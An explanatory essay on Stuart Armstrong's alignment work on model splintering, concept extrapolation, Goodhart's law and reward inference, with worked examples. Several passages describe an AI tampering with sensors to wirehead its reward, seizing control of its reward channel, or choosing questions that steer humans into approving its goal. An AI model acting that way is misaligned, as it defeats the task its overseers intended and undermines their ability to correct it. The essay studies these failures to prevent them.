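# Stuart Armstrong on model splintering and concept extrapolation in AI alignment

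## What is model splintering, and how can it be defined exactly?

Model splintering is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It arises when a concept that was clear in familiar circumstances becomes unclear in new ones. Suppose an image classifier learns the word "happy" from pictures in which every smiling face has the caption HAPPY and every other face has the caption SAD. It is then shown a smiling face with the caption SAD. The right answer is "happy" if its developers wanted it to read emotions, and "sad" if they wanted it to read captions. Both goals fit every training picture, so there is no way to tell from those pictures which one the developers meant.

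The smile and the caption are features, meaning properties that a model uses to describe a situation. They always occur together in the training data, the pictures the classifier learned from. The smiling face with the wrong caption is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data. Systems that act, such as robots, usually have a reward function instead of labels. This function gives each situation a score, which the system tries to maximize. These systems have the same problem. According to Armstrong (2023) and his co-authors, the training data lack the detail to determine the intended goal, and the AI settles on the simplest goal that fits, even if nobody intended it.

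### Four terms and where they came from

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term "model splintering" in August 2020, in a long online post full of examples. A technical companion followed the same month. In 2021 he reworked the mathematics in several more posts, collected in his sequence *Generalised models*. By 2022 he had shifted his emphasis from the problem to the remedy, concept extrapolation, which he was working on with Rebecca Gorman at a startup, Aligned AI. A second sequence of posts appeared under that heading. In June 2023, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), including Armstrong, summarised the work in a short academic primer, *Concept Extrapolation*.

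Armstrong and Gorman admitted that they had been lumping several ideas together, and in a joint post they separated four. Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts that were valid in one world-model when the system moves to another. A world-model is whatever a system uses to describe and predict its surroundings. If the breakdown leaves a goal, preference or reward function invalid, they call it value splintering, or reward splintering. Concept extrapolation, the response to model splintering, is extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another. When that concept is a value, a goal or a reward function, they call this value extrapolation, which is the response to value splintering.

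Both problems can arise without an AI. According to the primer, people before the twentieth century could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors extended the concept to brain death, and they will have to extend it again if medicine ever learns to rebuild brains. AXRP's episode *18* (2022), a podcast interview with Armstrong, includes an example from physics in which an AI with a concept of mass learns that the world obeys special relativity and has to carry the concept over.

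Franklin and colleagues argue that splintering is so widespread because human concepts are labels for bundles of correlated features, and a label stops applying well when those features no longer occur together. They exempt only concepts that people can formalise in mathematics. That exemption seems too broad if it includes physics, since Armstrong's own 2020 examples of splintering include the total rest mass of Newtonian mechanics, which can be expressed mathematically. The exemption is safer for pure mathematics, where no new observation can separate the features.

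### Models, refinements and gases

To say exactly when a concept has splintered, Armstrong needed a description of "a model" loose enough to cover Newtonian mechanics, general relativity, the gas laws and the decision models of machine learning. What these have in common, he observed, is that once you know some facts you can deduce others, at least with some probability. He therefore wrote a model as

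M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. Each feature has a name and a range of possible values, and Armstrong lets a feature take several values at once (the frequency of white light) or none (the height of white light). E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes extreme speeds, energies and gravitational fields. Q is a probability distribution over E that gives the model's predictions as conditional probabilities. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

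A refinement is a new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, that covers every situation the old one covered and is better by some stated criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. The first half of that needs a way to match the two models up. Armstrong uses a map q that takes some of the new environments, a subset E′₀ of E′, back to old ones, and requires that q reach every old environment at least once. Several new environments may land on the same old one. The second half is a comparison of predictions. To get the new model's answer to an old question, trace the old environments back through q and ask Q′ about what you find there:

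Q′₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q′(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

If these predictions are at least as good as Q's, M′ is a refinement of M.

Gases are a simple example. The old model has four features (pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas), and its Q is the ideal gas law, which relates them in the same way for every gas. Its E is ordinary temperatures and pressures, where the law roughly holds. The new model adds one feature, the volume per mole that the molecules themselves take up, so it can express the van der Waals equation, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure is one environment in the old model but several in the new one, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The map q drops the added feature and sends them all back to "a litre of gas". Averaged over the different gases, the van der Waals predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones,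 so the new model is a refinement of the old one.

Such a step need not cause problems. A controller whose goal is to keep the pressure low can keep that goal, because pressure is still a feature and has the same meaning as before.

### Rubes and bleggs

Goals enter through what Armstrong calls refactoring. Let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

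R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every e′ in E′₀

The formula puts no condition on the environments in E′ that lie outside E′₀, and this is where the trouble comes from.

Armstrong illustrates model splintering with an example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles rubes, which are red cubes that are smooth and dark, and bleggs, which are blue eggs that are furred and glow. The training data contain 500 of each, and the AI's reward is the number of red objects. "Count the cubes" is a refactoring of that reward because it gives the same score on all the training data. So is any weighted sum of the counts of red, smooth, cube and dark objects whose weights add up to one. In one of his examples, an AI learns an odd sum: one point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth, half a point for being dark, and minus one point for being red. On the training data, this gives 500 + 250 + 250 −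 500 = 500. The AI then encounters 100 red, furred, glowing eggs.

| Reward function | 500 rubes and 500 bleggs | With 100 red, furred, glowing eggs added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count red objects | 500 | 600 |
| Count cubes | 500 | 500 |
| Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red | 500 | 400 |

All three rules worked perfectly the day before, but they give different results for the new eggs. One rule counts them as rubes, the next does not count them at all, and the odd mixture counts each of them as a loss. An AI that followed the mixture would benefit from getting rid of them.

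The mixture's minus sign on red is harmless as long as the old correlations hold. If the AI sees only a patch of red, it can infer from Q that the object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, and the total is plus one, as it should be. Extra features are also harmless by themselves. If the AI learns to distinguish red rubes from reddish-purple ones, it can count both shades and all the rules still agree. The rules disagree about the goal only when the AI has to consider objects that break the pattern.

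Armstrong says that a refinement splinters R if R has no unique natural refactoring on the new model. A natural refactoring is one that also meets some standard of naturalness or simplicity. Without this restriction, any disagreement between refactorings would count as splintering, and every goal would splinter all the time. For example, if one new object is a perfect rube in every respect, "count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" both match the training data but disagree about the new object, and nobody would call that a real ambiguity. Armstrong defines splintering for a single feature by turning the feature into a reward (one point when it takes a given value, none otherwise) and checking whether that reward splinters.

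The definition now depends on the word "natural", as Armstrong acknowledged when he called some of his own terms "weaselly". He never fixed a measure of simplicity. The result also depends on how one writes the features, since a rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of departures from a standard temperature. His longer version requires only approximate agreement with the old reward, and he suggested that one should probably speak of degrees of naturalness and degrees of splintering. That seems right, but two people with different measures of simplicity could then disagree about whether the same AI's goal had splintered at all.

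A series of natural refactorings can give a different result from a single direct one. Suppose a model has only colour as a feature, and everything red in its training environment is a cube. When the model is extended to a wider world, still with colour alone, the natural reward is "count red objects", and it stays the same when shape is then added as a feature. Going directly from the training environment to the final model instead gives two natural candidates, counting red objects and counting cubes. The intermediate step hides this ambiguity. Armstrong concludes that an AI should check for splintering against the model of its original training environment and never against the latest version of its goal. A later post, *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, describes a similar problem, in which the rule that tells dogs from other things in one setting may, once extended, classify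 black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles.

Armstrong later marked the technical post of 2020 as largely superseded, and *Generalised models as a category* (2021) recasts the material in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the transformations between them. The new version keeps the triple of F, E and Q, but Q no longer has to assign a probability to everything or add up to one. A relation r replaces the one-way map q and pairs environments of one model with compatible environments of the other. If A is any set of environments in the first model and r(A) is everything paired with it in the second, then the probability of A cannot exceed that of r(A), or Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)), and the same holds in reverse. A refinement becomes a special case, a relation of this kind followed by an improvement in Q.

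This is tidier, but the work was unfinished. Armstrong wrote that he was not fully convinced by category theory as a tool, though he later said that the exercise had taught him how to connect models. *"Generalised" models*, his slides for a 2021 talk, lists as weaknesses that features and improvements to Q fit poorly into the new framework. The the second weakness matters because learning consists largely of improving Q. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, concludes more bluntly that nobody had yet identified the right class of transformations, and that category theory has very little to work on until someone does. The rest of this discussion needs only the 2020 definitions.

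### Why study the step and not the ideal?

Much theoretical work on AI starts from an ideal reasoner and studies how closely a practical system can approach it. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. Armstrong thinks this is the wrong place to look for splintering. If AIXI's observations forced it from classical physics to quantum mechanics, it would handle the change well by moving probability from one set of programs to another. But it does that after every observation, and nothing in its procedure distinguishes the shift that left its goals without a clear meaning. Someone who watches a system move from one imperfect model to the next can see when it should be cautious or ask for help.

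His second reason is that there is no complete moral system for an AI to approximate, whether people discover morality or construct it. People have moral rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them. An AI also doesn't need an answer for every conceivable universe. If people in a factory remove the strange objects first, a sorting robot doesn't need a full theory of what makes a blegg, only a way to handle the ambiguities that get past the filter. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, applies the same idea to language, where two agents can share the phrase "human being" without either of them having a definition in terms of physics.

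The argument about AIXI is good but limited. It shows that one ideal reasoner raises no alarm, and someone could presumably add one to such a design. Armstrong says that his advice on when to be cautious is almost the same as that of an earlier method that assumes a full set of possible "true" rewards. The ethical argument seems to me stronger than necessary for sorting robots, but about right for the concepts people care about most.

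Armstrong uses honour as an example of a concept that has already splintered. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had built an AI and that Homer had instructed it to increase people's honour. Homer would have meant one definite thing by the word. We now see in it reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity, a code of conduct and a right to go first through the door, which no longer occur together. Armstrong says it would be no use advising Homer to drop honour and adopt our concepts, because ours will splinter too. The useful question is how Homer could best have extended the concept he had.

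Happiness may be the next concept to splinter. A happy person today typically has friends, good health, some freedom and interesting thoughts. They are also made of carbon, remember yesterday and have a sense of identity. We can already say that being made of carbon isn't necessary for happiness. It is much harder to say whether something with no continuity of experience could be happy, and Armstrong thinks people will have to choose an answer because there isn't one to discover. He still rules out some answers, such as counting a statue of a happy person, or a story about one, as happy.

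His 2021 slides give a less science-fictional human example, a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could hold strong loyalties without ever having to rank them. Within a few years Yugoslavia had broken up, and those loyalties conflicted. Even careful questioning in 1985 might not have revealed which the person would put first, since they may not have had a ranking. Armstrong wants an AI to be able to tell this situation from the ordinary one in which people have a definite preference but have described it badly. More feedback fixes the ordinary situation but not this one.

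### Is it a new problem?

Armstrong presented splintering as a more general way to think about what machine learning already called distribution shift, where a system meets data unlike its training data. One commenter on the 2020 post thought the link was weak, and gave the example of a classifier that is trained on black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. A white cat takes the classifier out of distribution, but its features and probabilities stay the same, so it hasn't refined its model. On this view, a system can go out of distribution without splintering, because splintering happens when the system updates its own model.

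Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one case might carry over to the other. The commenter said it matters for prevention, because the first danger calls for improving the system's surroundings or teaching it to notice unfamiliar inputs, while the second calls for changing how it updates itself. They agreed that once a system is in trouble, the remedies may be much the same. Armstrong added that he cared most about remedies the system could carry out itself, without anyone switching it off.

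Armstrong's formalism already covers the white cat, though the commenter has a point about causes. In his technical post, Armstrong counts it as a refinement when F stays the same and only E grows, and his example is the move from a training environment to a wider test environment. By 2023 the distinction had almost disappeared from the definitions. Franklin and colleagues describe splintering as a change in the environment and call it a variation on out-of-distribution behaviour.

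The same commenter proposed avoiding the problem by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which no change of model will affect. Peter de Blanc had considered and rejected this approach nine years before Armstrong's post. He argued that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about, and that the agent may tamper with it. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is the closest precursor to Armstrong's work. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal, expressed in terms of the old model, may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

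To solve this, De Blanc built a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, choosing the one that made each model best at simulating the other. He then gave each new state the old score of whatever it mapped to. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five cells. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

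Like de Blanc's method, Armstrong's refactoring scores new states by mapping them to old ones, but the two maps differ in coverage. De Blanc's φ assigns every new state to old ones, with probabilities, so it always returns a score. It would have to place a red, furred egg somewhere among the rubes and bleggs. Armstrong's q covers only the new environments that correspond to old ones, and his definition leaves the egg as an open question. De Blanc's approach is more useful for the corridor, where there is a sensible answer, but for happiness it would produce a score whether or not anyone had grounds for one.

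The comparison with underspecification is harder. Jacy Reese Anthis, in a comment on the four definitions, welcomed the attempt at precision but asked how splintering differed from this and other established ideas in machine learning, and whether the only difference was the alignment setting. Underspecification means that several different models do equally well on the usual test, accuracy on held-out data. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* describes two image classifiers with similar accuracy. One may rely on shape and the other on texture, in which case they may make very different predictions out of distribution. The rube factory is the same situation, with "cube" in place of shape and "red" in place of texture.

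For a system whose features never change, it is hard to see any difference beyond the name. A difference appears when the system learns new features. In Armstrong's example, the AI finds out only after training that rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. "Count the objects with palladium in them" then becomes another goal that fits all the training data, and it conflicts with the others if the wider world contains plenty of rubes with vanadium in them. Comparing the classifiers that training could have produced would not have revealed this goal, because none of them had palladium as a feature. Similarly, Homer did not yet have any reason to draw the distinctions that later split the concept of honour.

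## What should a system do once its goal has split, and what has this to do with Goodhart's law?

In Armstrong's procedure, the AI detects that its training reward now has several natural refactorings, lists them as candidates, and then chooses one or combines several. His standard example is an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. Both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" fit the training data.

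### Noticing the split and listing the candidates

As in the rube factory, a system should not raise the alarm just because it finds a new feature. Suppose an AI's reward is the number of customers who click a button to say they were happy, and it later learns to recognise their smiles. Clicks and smiles conflict as goals only once smiling customers leave without clicking and bored ones click at random.

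Armstrong proposed a measure for this. Give each candidate reward r a weight f(r), which is larger the simpler r is and the better it fits the training data. Let m(r) be the most the AI could expect to score if it pursued r alone. The amount of splintering is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term adds up what the AI could score by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is the highest total it can score with a single policy. If one policy is best for every candidate, the difference is zero. If two equally weighted candidates each score at most 1 and compete for the same budget, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the difference exceeds some threshold, the AI should treat its goal as split. The threshold means little unless the candidates are scored on a common scale.

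Armstrong told AXRP that getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing from it, and that it deserves more emphasis. Most discussion of the method has been about the choice. Ordinary machine learning produces one candidate, and ensembles (groups of models trained on the same task) produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but only because someone has already spelled out the possibilities and their probabilities. Once an AI is undecided between making people happy and making videos of happy people, he said, most of the problem is solved, since its developers can tell it which they meant or it can try to satisfy both. Neither remedy works if "make people happy" is missing from the list.

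A list of candidates can also be far too long. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other fragments. He suggests using new, unlabelled data to narrow the list. If the new images show zeros above ones, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, other candidates are useful. This seems sensible, though it means nobody can complete the list before the AI has encountered, or at least imagined, the situations that break the old pattern.

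### Asking a human

The obvious way for the system to choose between candidate goals is to ask a human. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat them. If it had presented both as possible targets, any radiologist could have picked the right one. Armstrong still calls asking a human a stopgap, suitable for systems much less intelligent than people, such as those that existed in 2022.

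His reason is that a sufficiently capable AI can predict how people will answer its questions. If one question would lead people to endorse one goal and another question a different goal, the AI chooses its own goal by choosing which question to ask, and people only approve it. Developers could train the AI on examples of honest and manipulative questions, but those examples also come from people, and eventually the AI could predict, and so steer, what they label as manipulative. Armstrong concludes that people then have nothing left to teach the AI, and it must extend its goals by its own judgement, preferably with some extra caution built in.

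Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who likes the general approach, sees a problem well before that stage. He is cautiously optimistic that an AI could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict, but he doesn't know what should happen next. An image classifier can print out a few pictures for someone to label. A more advanced AI might find that one inscrutably complicated concept in its world-model no longer coincides with another, and nobody knows how to write code that turns this into a question for a human. One could instead make the AI want to find out what people want and leave it to work out how to ask. But then, as Byrnes points out, asking can no longer safeguard that part of the AI's motivation, because the asking depends on it.

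A reader of a 2022 talk by Gorman and Armstrong raised a related difficulty by asking what would make an AI consult anyone if external rewards still train it in the usual way and it has an incentive to take control of those rewards. Listing candidate rewards does not answer this, because the AI must also act on the list, and the procedure includes little about how to build an AI that does.

### A conservative mix

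Instead of choosing one candidate goal, the system can use a conservative mix, a combined goal that scores badly if any candidate scores very badly. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either one happy human or ten videos of happy humans. The AI could maximise the sum of the two counts or the sum of their logarithms.

| Units spent on humans | Happy humans | Videos | Plain sum | log(humans) + log(videos) |
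| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | minus infinity |
| 10 | 10 | 900 | 910 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | minus infinity |

The plain sum is highest with 1,000 videos and no humans. The sum of logarithms is highest with 50 humans and 500 videos. A logarithm has diminishing returns, so going from 1 human to 2 adds as much as going from 250 videos to 500. The low price of videos also stops mattering, because a factor of ten inside a logarithm only adds a constant. Under a stricter rule, which maximises whichever count is smaller, the AI would buy about 91 of each, but that result depends on the units. If the AI counted videos in packs of ten, the same rule would give 50 humans and 500 videos.

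The mix protects against choosing the wrong goal, but here it does so by giving up half the resources. That share grows with the number of candidates. With 100 unrelated candidates, the sum of logarithms gives each of them one unit of the budget, so only one unit goes to the happy humans people wanted. The mix also doesn't protect a goal that isn't on the list. Armstrong told AXRP that it was a placeholder and not a full method, and he accepts that it works badly for candidates that are exact opposites.

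### What uncertainty does to Goodhart's law

The 1,000 videos illustrate Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. In the training data, every video of a happy person had a happy person in it, so the number of videos was a good proxy for the goal. It stops being one when an AI looks for the easiest way to make videos, because the AI will find ways that need no people.

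Goodhart's law has milder forms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* starts with regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest values of the proxy gives a high value of the goal but also a lot of lucky noise, so the goal is predictably lower than the proxy suggests. In extremal Goodhart, which includes the example of the videos, pushing the proxy to extreme values leads to situations unlike those in which it matched the goal.

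In posts from 2019 onwards, Armstrong argues that an AI that knows it is uncertain about its goal can avoid much of the damage. But he thinks uncertainty alone doesn't call for compromise. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of squares. The robot thinks there is a 50.1% chance that its true reward is one point for each turn on the left-hand square, and a 49.9% chance that the reward is for the right-hand one. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, because going back and forth wastes turns in between. This looks like a disaster for anyone who wanted the robot on the right, though even that person would have accepted the rule "go for the likelier one" before knowing which reward would come out as likelier.

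Armstrong argues that we still fear such extreme results because we know things about our values that the robot's problem leaves out. One is that they have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. If, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth only 1/(log n + 1), its value falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. The robot's best plan is then to return to both squares infinitely often, as long as each reward has some chance of being the right one. A compromise can also have a higher expected reward. If a new square earns 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, the robot's expected reward there is 0.60 points a turn, compared with 0.50 on the left.

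Some candidates, like the videos, are also much easier to satisfy than others, so they attract most of the effort. Armstrong's remedy is to rescale all the candidates. He has no such remedy for a true goal that is too complicated to get much probability, or that is missing from the candidates. He called this probably the most important problem in the area, and three years later he said much the same about concept extrapolation on AXRP.

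In *All I know is Goodhart*, also from 2019, he asked how much an AI could gain from knowing only that Goodhart's law exists. The true goal U equals the proxy V plus some difference W. If every possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel and the AI simply maximises V. But the AI may also know that maximising V is worse for the true goal than some default policy. In his example, V counts straight pieces of metal and U counts nails. Suppose the default produces 10 pieces of metal, all of them nails, while maximising V produces 1,000 pieces and no nails. The opposite W would make the true goal "twice the pieces of metal minus the nails", which scores 10 under the default and 2,000 under maximisation. The AI can rule this goal out because it knows that maximising V does worse than the default. The remaining differences no longer cancel, so the AI stops maximising V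 blindly.

His readers quickly found the limits. One pointed out that the extra knowledge concerns a single policy, and the AI could switch to a slightly different one that exploits the proxy in another way. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information is of limited use. Another reader gave an example in which someone's true goal is x + 2y, but they maximise x because y has always been 10. As x rises from 2 to 10, the value of the true goal rises from 22 to 30. But x and y draw on a common pool of 20, so raising x further to 20 reduces y to zero and the true goal to 20. The person could not have worked out that they should stop at 10 just from knowing that Goodhart's law exists.

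Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, rejected the broader claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He had earlier written that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but now thought it doesn't fully beat even that. Armstrong continued to defend averaging over possible goals, but in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) he accepted that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will often push the others to extremes. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, since uncertainty helps only with goals the AI has thought of.

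### Splintering without optimisation

Franklin and colleagues treat Goodhart's law as one of the problems that concept extrapolation could help to solve. Goodhart's law overlaps heavily with model splintering because optimisation tends to lead a system into unfamiliar situations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes optimising a policy against a learned reward as, in effect, a distribution shift. An AI may also break a correlation through its own actions. For example, if its goal is to enforce the law and it becomes powerful enough to change the law, "enforce the law" no longer has one clear meaning. Armstrong wants extra caution in such cases.

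Splintering and Goodhart's law are separate problems, and neither includes the other. The old concept of death split when surgeons learned to restart hearts, though nobody was optimising a proxy for death. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the newer example of a system that learns to value transparency in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce fluent explanations that don't match their reasoning, transparency may mean clarity or faithfulness, and the training never distinguished the two. Goodhart's law can also apply without splintering. A school that admits the top scorers on a noisy test will find them slightly less able than their scores suggested. This is regressional Goodhart, and the concept of ability remains clear. Making an AI optimise less hard would therefore not prevent all splintering.

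### Penalising the unfamiliar

Another of Armstrong's proposals tries to keep the AI near situations in which its goal is still clear. A reward learned in training ignores anything that was always present there. An AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with humanoid robots, since none of its examples, happy or sad, was a robot. His 2020 post therefore adds a measure of how typical a situation e is, log Q(e), where Q is the probability that the training model gives it. This is close to zero for common situations and very negative for rare ones. He combined it with the training reward R as follows:

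(max R − R) × log Q

Here max R is the highest reward in training. The formula fails when R reaches this maximum, because the first factor is then zero and the penalty disappears, however strange the situation. Suppose max R is 10. An ordinary situation with R = 8 and a probability of one in ten scores 2 × (−2.3) = −4.6. A bizarre one with R = 10 and a probability of one in a million scores 0, so the AI chooses it. If the same formula is used in a wider world where R exceeds 10, both factors are negative, so the score is positive and rises as the situation becomes less probable.

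Armstrong mentioned an additive alternative, but his version adds a multiple of this same product to R. The penalty still disappears at the maximum, and with a multiple of one, the bizarre situation scores 10 and the ordinary one 3.4. Adding a multiple of log Q instead, R + α log Q, works better. With α = 1, the ordinary situation scores 5.7 and the bizarre one −3.8. But with α = 0.1, the bizarre one again scores higher, 8.6 to 7.8, so someone has to choose α, which sets how heavily strangeness counts against reward.

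Armstrong recognised that even a repaired formula would penalise too much. If time is a feature, every moment after training is untypical. He suggests exempting some features, such as the date, and adding robots to the training data as negative examples. Both fixes require people to know in advance which features matter. In his example of an automatic taxi, all the passengers in the training data survived and all the cars were yellow, so a system could not learn from those data alone that survival matters more than the colour of the car.

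### Wireheading and symbol grounding

Wireheading is when a system raises its reward signal without bringing about what the signal was meant to measure. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI tasked with reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. If it learns to interfere with the sensors, it can lower their readings without removing any carbon dioxide. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for an agent than working on the task.

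In Armstrong's terms, "low carbon dioxide" and "low readings" were a single goal in training and are now two. An AI that represents the gas and the readings as separate features can notice the split before it acts, and then ask or become cautious. He also hopes for a formula that identifies wireheading without referring to human values. It would use the fact that a measuring device is usually much smaller than the thing it measures. He told AXRP that he gave 40% odds that a sufficiently clear formula exists. One of his examples shows why it might not. An AI that has to raise air pressure would plainly be wireheading if it built a small pressurised dome around every barometer, but not if it built one dome around the whole planet. If the small domes grow and merge, there is no obvious point at which this stops being wireheading.

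The formula would matter most for symbol grounding, the problem of making an AI's internal symbols refer to the right things in the world. Armstrong says that for an AI trained on videos, the wireheading explanation always fits best, because the reward really was computed from the videos. He conjectures that the intended explanation fits almost as well. An AI with a good model of the world would find it much easier to connect the videos with people who are sometimes happy than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If a formula removed the wireheading candidates, the best remaining explanation might be roughly what the developers wanted, and they could define happiness by pointing to examples.

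He calls this a strong belief and says he has not proved it. One reader objected that a detailed world-model allows exponentially many hypotheses, which would leave "happy humans" with a tiny share of the probability. Another replied that "happy humans" also has exponentially many variants, and all of them count if pursuing them makes people happy. The first reader answered that this works only if the extra details are irrelevant to happiness, because each relevant detail enlarges the space of hypotheses much faster than it enlarges the part where people are happy.

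## Is safe extrapolation possible in principle, and does alignment depend on it?

Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolating values safely must succeed or that it must fail. This follows from his view that there is no complete moral system for an AI to approximate, only pieces of values that contradict each other when someone tries to extend them. Without one true answer, there is no guarantee that any method could work, but an AI also can't fail just by missing that answer. Armstrong would accept any extension that people could live with.

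Armstrong's formal model doesn't settle whether safe extrapolation is possible. He found it easy to build toy worlds where extrapolation works and others where it fails. It works if the builder starts from the finished concept and treats the everyday versions as approximations to it, which is roughly how physics turned out. Extrapolation fails when there are too many options and a bad choice does too much harm. He said the difficulty of the real case is far more a question for experiment than for theory.

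One of Armstrong's favourite historical examples is the statement that all men are created equal. The people who wrote it didn't have votes for women in mind, yet he thinks the idea follows fairly directly from it. But the people who approve of such results are the ones who inherited them. Armstrong made much the same point in an online discussion of contraception. People used to want sex and children together, contraception separated the two, and we now mostly think that enjoying sex without having children was true to the old values. He thinks a survey beforehand would have found very mixed opinions. History therefore shows that people can extend values in ways their descendants endorse, which is weaker evidence that extrapolation is safe than it first appears.

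### A value that reverses

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Armstrong a harder case. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, keeps getting longer, so on almost any day its length is new to the training data. Suppose an AI has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. One candidate is that he always wants it high, and another is that he wants it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Both fit all the data so far. Once the blockchain passes that length, any balance that is good under one candidate is bad under the other, so a conservative mix of the two cannot guide the AI.

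Armstrong agreed that no mix can satisfy both a candidate that values human happiness and one that values extreme suffering. He also agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing. By his 2020 definition, a longer blockchain wouldn't splinter the goal, because a rule that reverses at some arbitrary block isn't a natural refactoring. Whether or not the goal splinters, the AI has to recognise the reversing rule as a bad candidate, and Filan wanted to know what code would do that.

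Armstrong had several answers. A preference for simple rules counts against a rule with a switch, because the switch makes it more complicated, though he didn't want to rely on that. Other human values don't suddenly invert, so it would be surprising if this one did. If Filan wanted his balance to fall after a certain date, he would probably have left some trace of it, such as a plan to cash out. People would also tend to say no if you asked whether their values should flip when a blockchain grows, which is a meta-preference, or a preference about their own preferences. Armstrong imagined scoring every candidate on criteria like these and picking the one with the best total. Programmers could also add a rule against random reversals by hand.

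Armstrong also suggested that the odd candidates might cancel out. If the present strength of Filan's wish for money is +1, the two original candidates, +1 and −1, average to zero, and the AI would stop caring about the balance. Armstrong replied that a candidate that suddenly cares twice as much is just as reasonable as one that reverses. With all three weighted equally, the average is (1 − 1 + 2)/3, or about 0.67, and the AI still wants the balance to be high. But if the list also includes a candidate that wants it low twice as strongly, the average is zero again. The average depends on where the candidates are centred, and Filan was asking why they should be centred on the present value.

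Filan's other example is an event that switches off everyone's consciousness. This would also be a single new feature, but in response an AI should change what it does about bank balances. To ignore the blockchain and react to the loss of consciousness, the AI has to know which of them people care about. Armstrong conceded that we use our own judgement to see the difference.

### Why simplicity is not enough

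He had good reason not to lean on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a preference for simple explanations cannot recover what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation, and looks for pairs that satisfy

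p(R) = π

Every possible R belongs to some such pair, because p can be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Suppose someone drinks tea every morning. They may like tea and plan well, hate tea and always choose what they like least, or want nothing and drink tea by reflex. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

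Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They define the negative of a planner as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits the behaviour equally well, and its program is only slightly longer because it adds two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite. Nor can we use it to rule out the description in which the tea-drinker wants nothing, which is about as short as any description of the behaviour can be. This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew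 the right pair.

The paper also conjectures that the true pair is more complicated than these degenerate ones. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours wrong values over the true ones.

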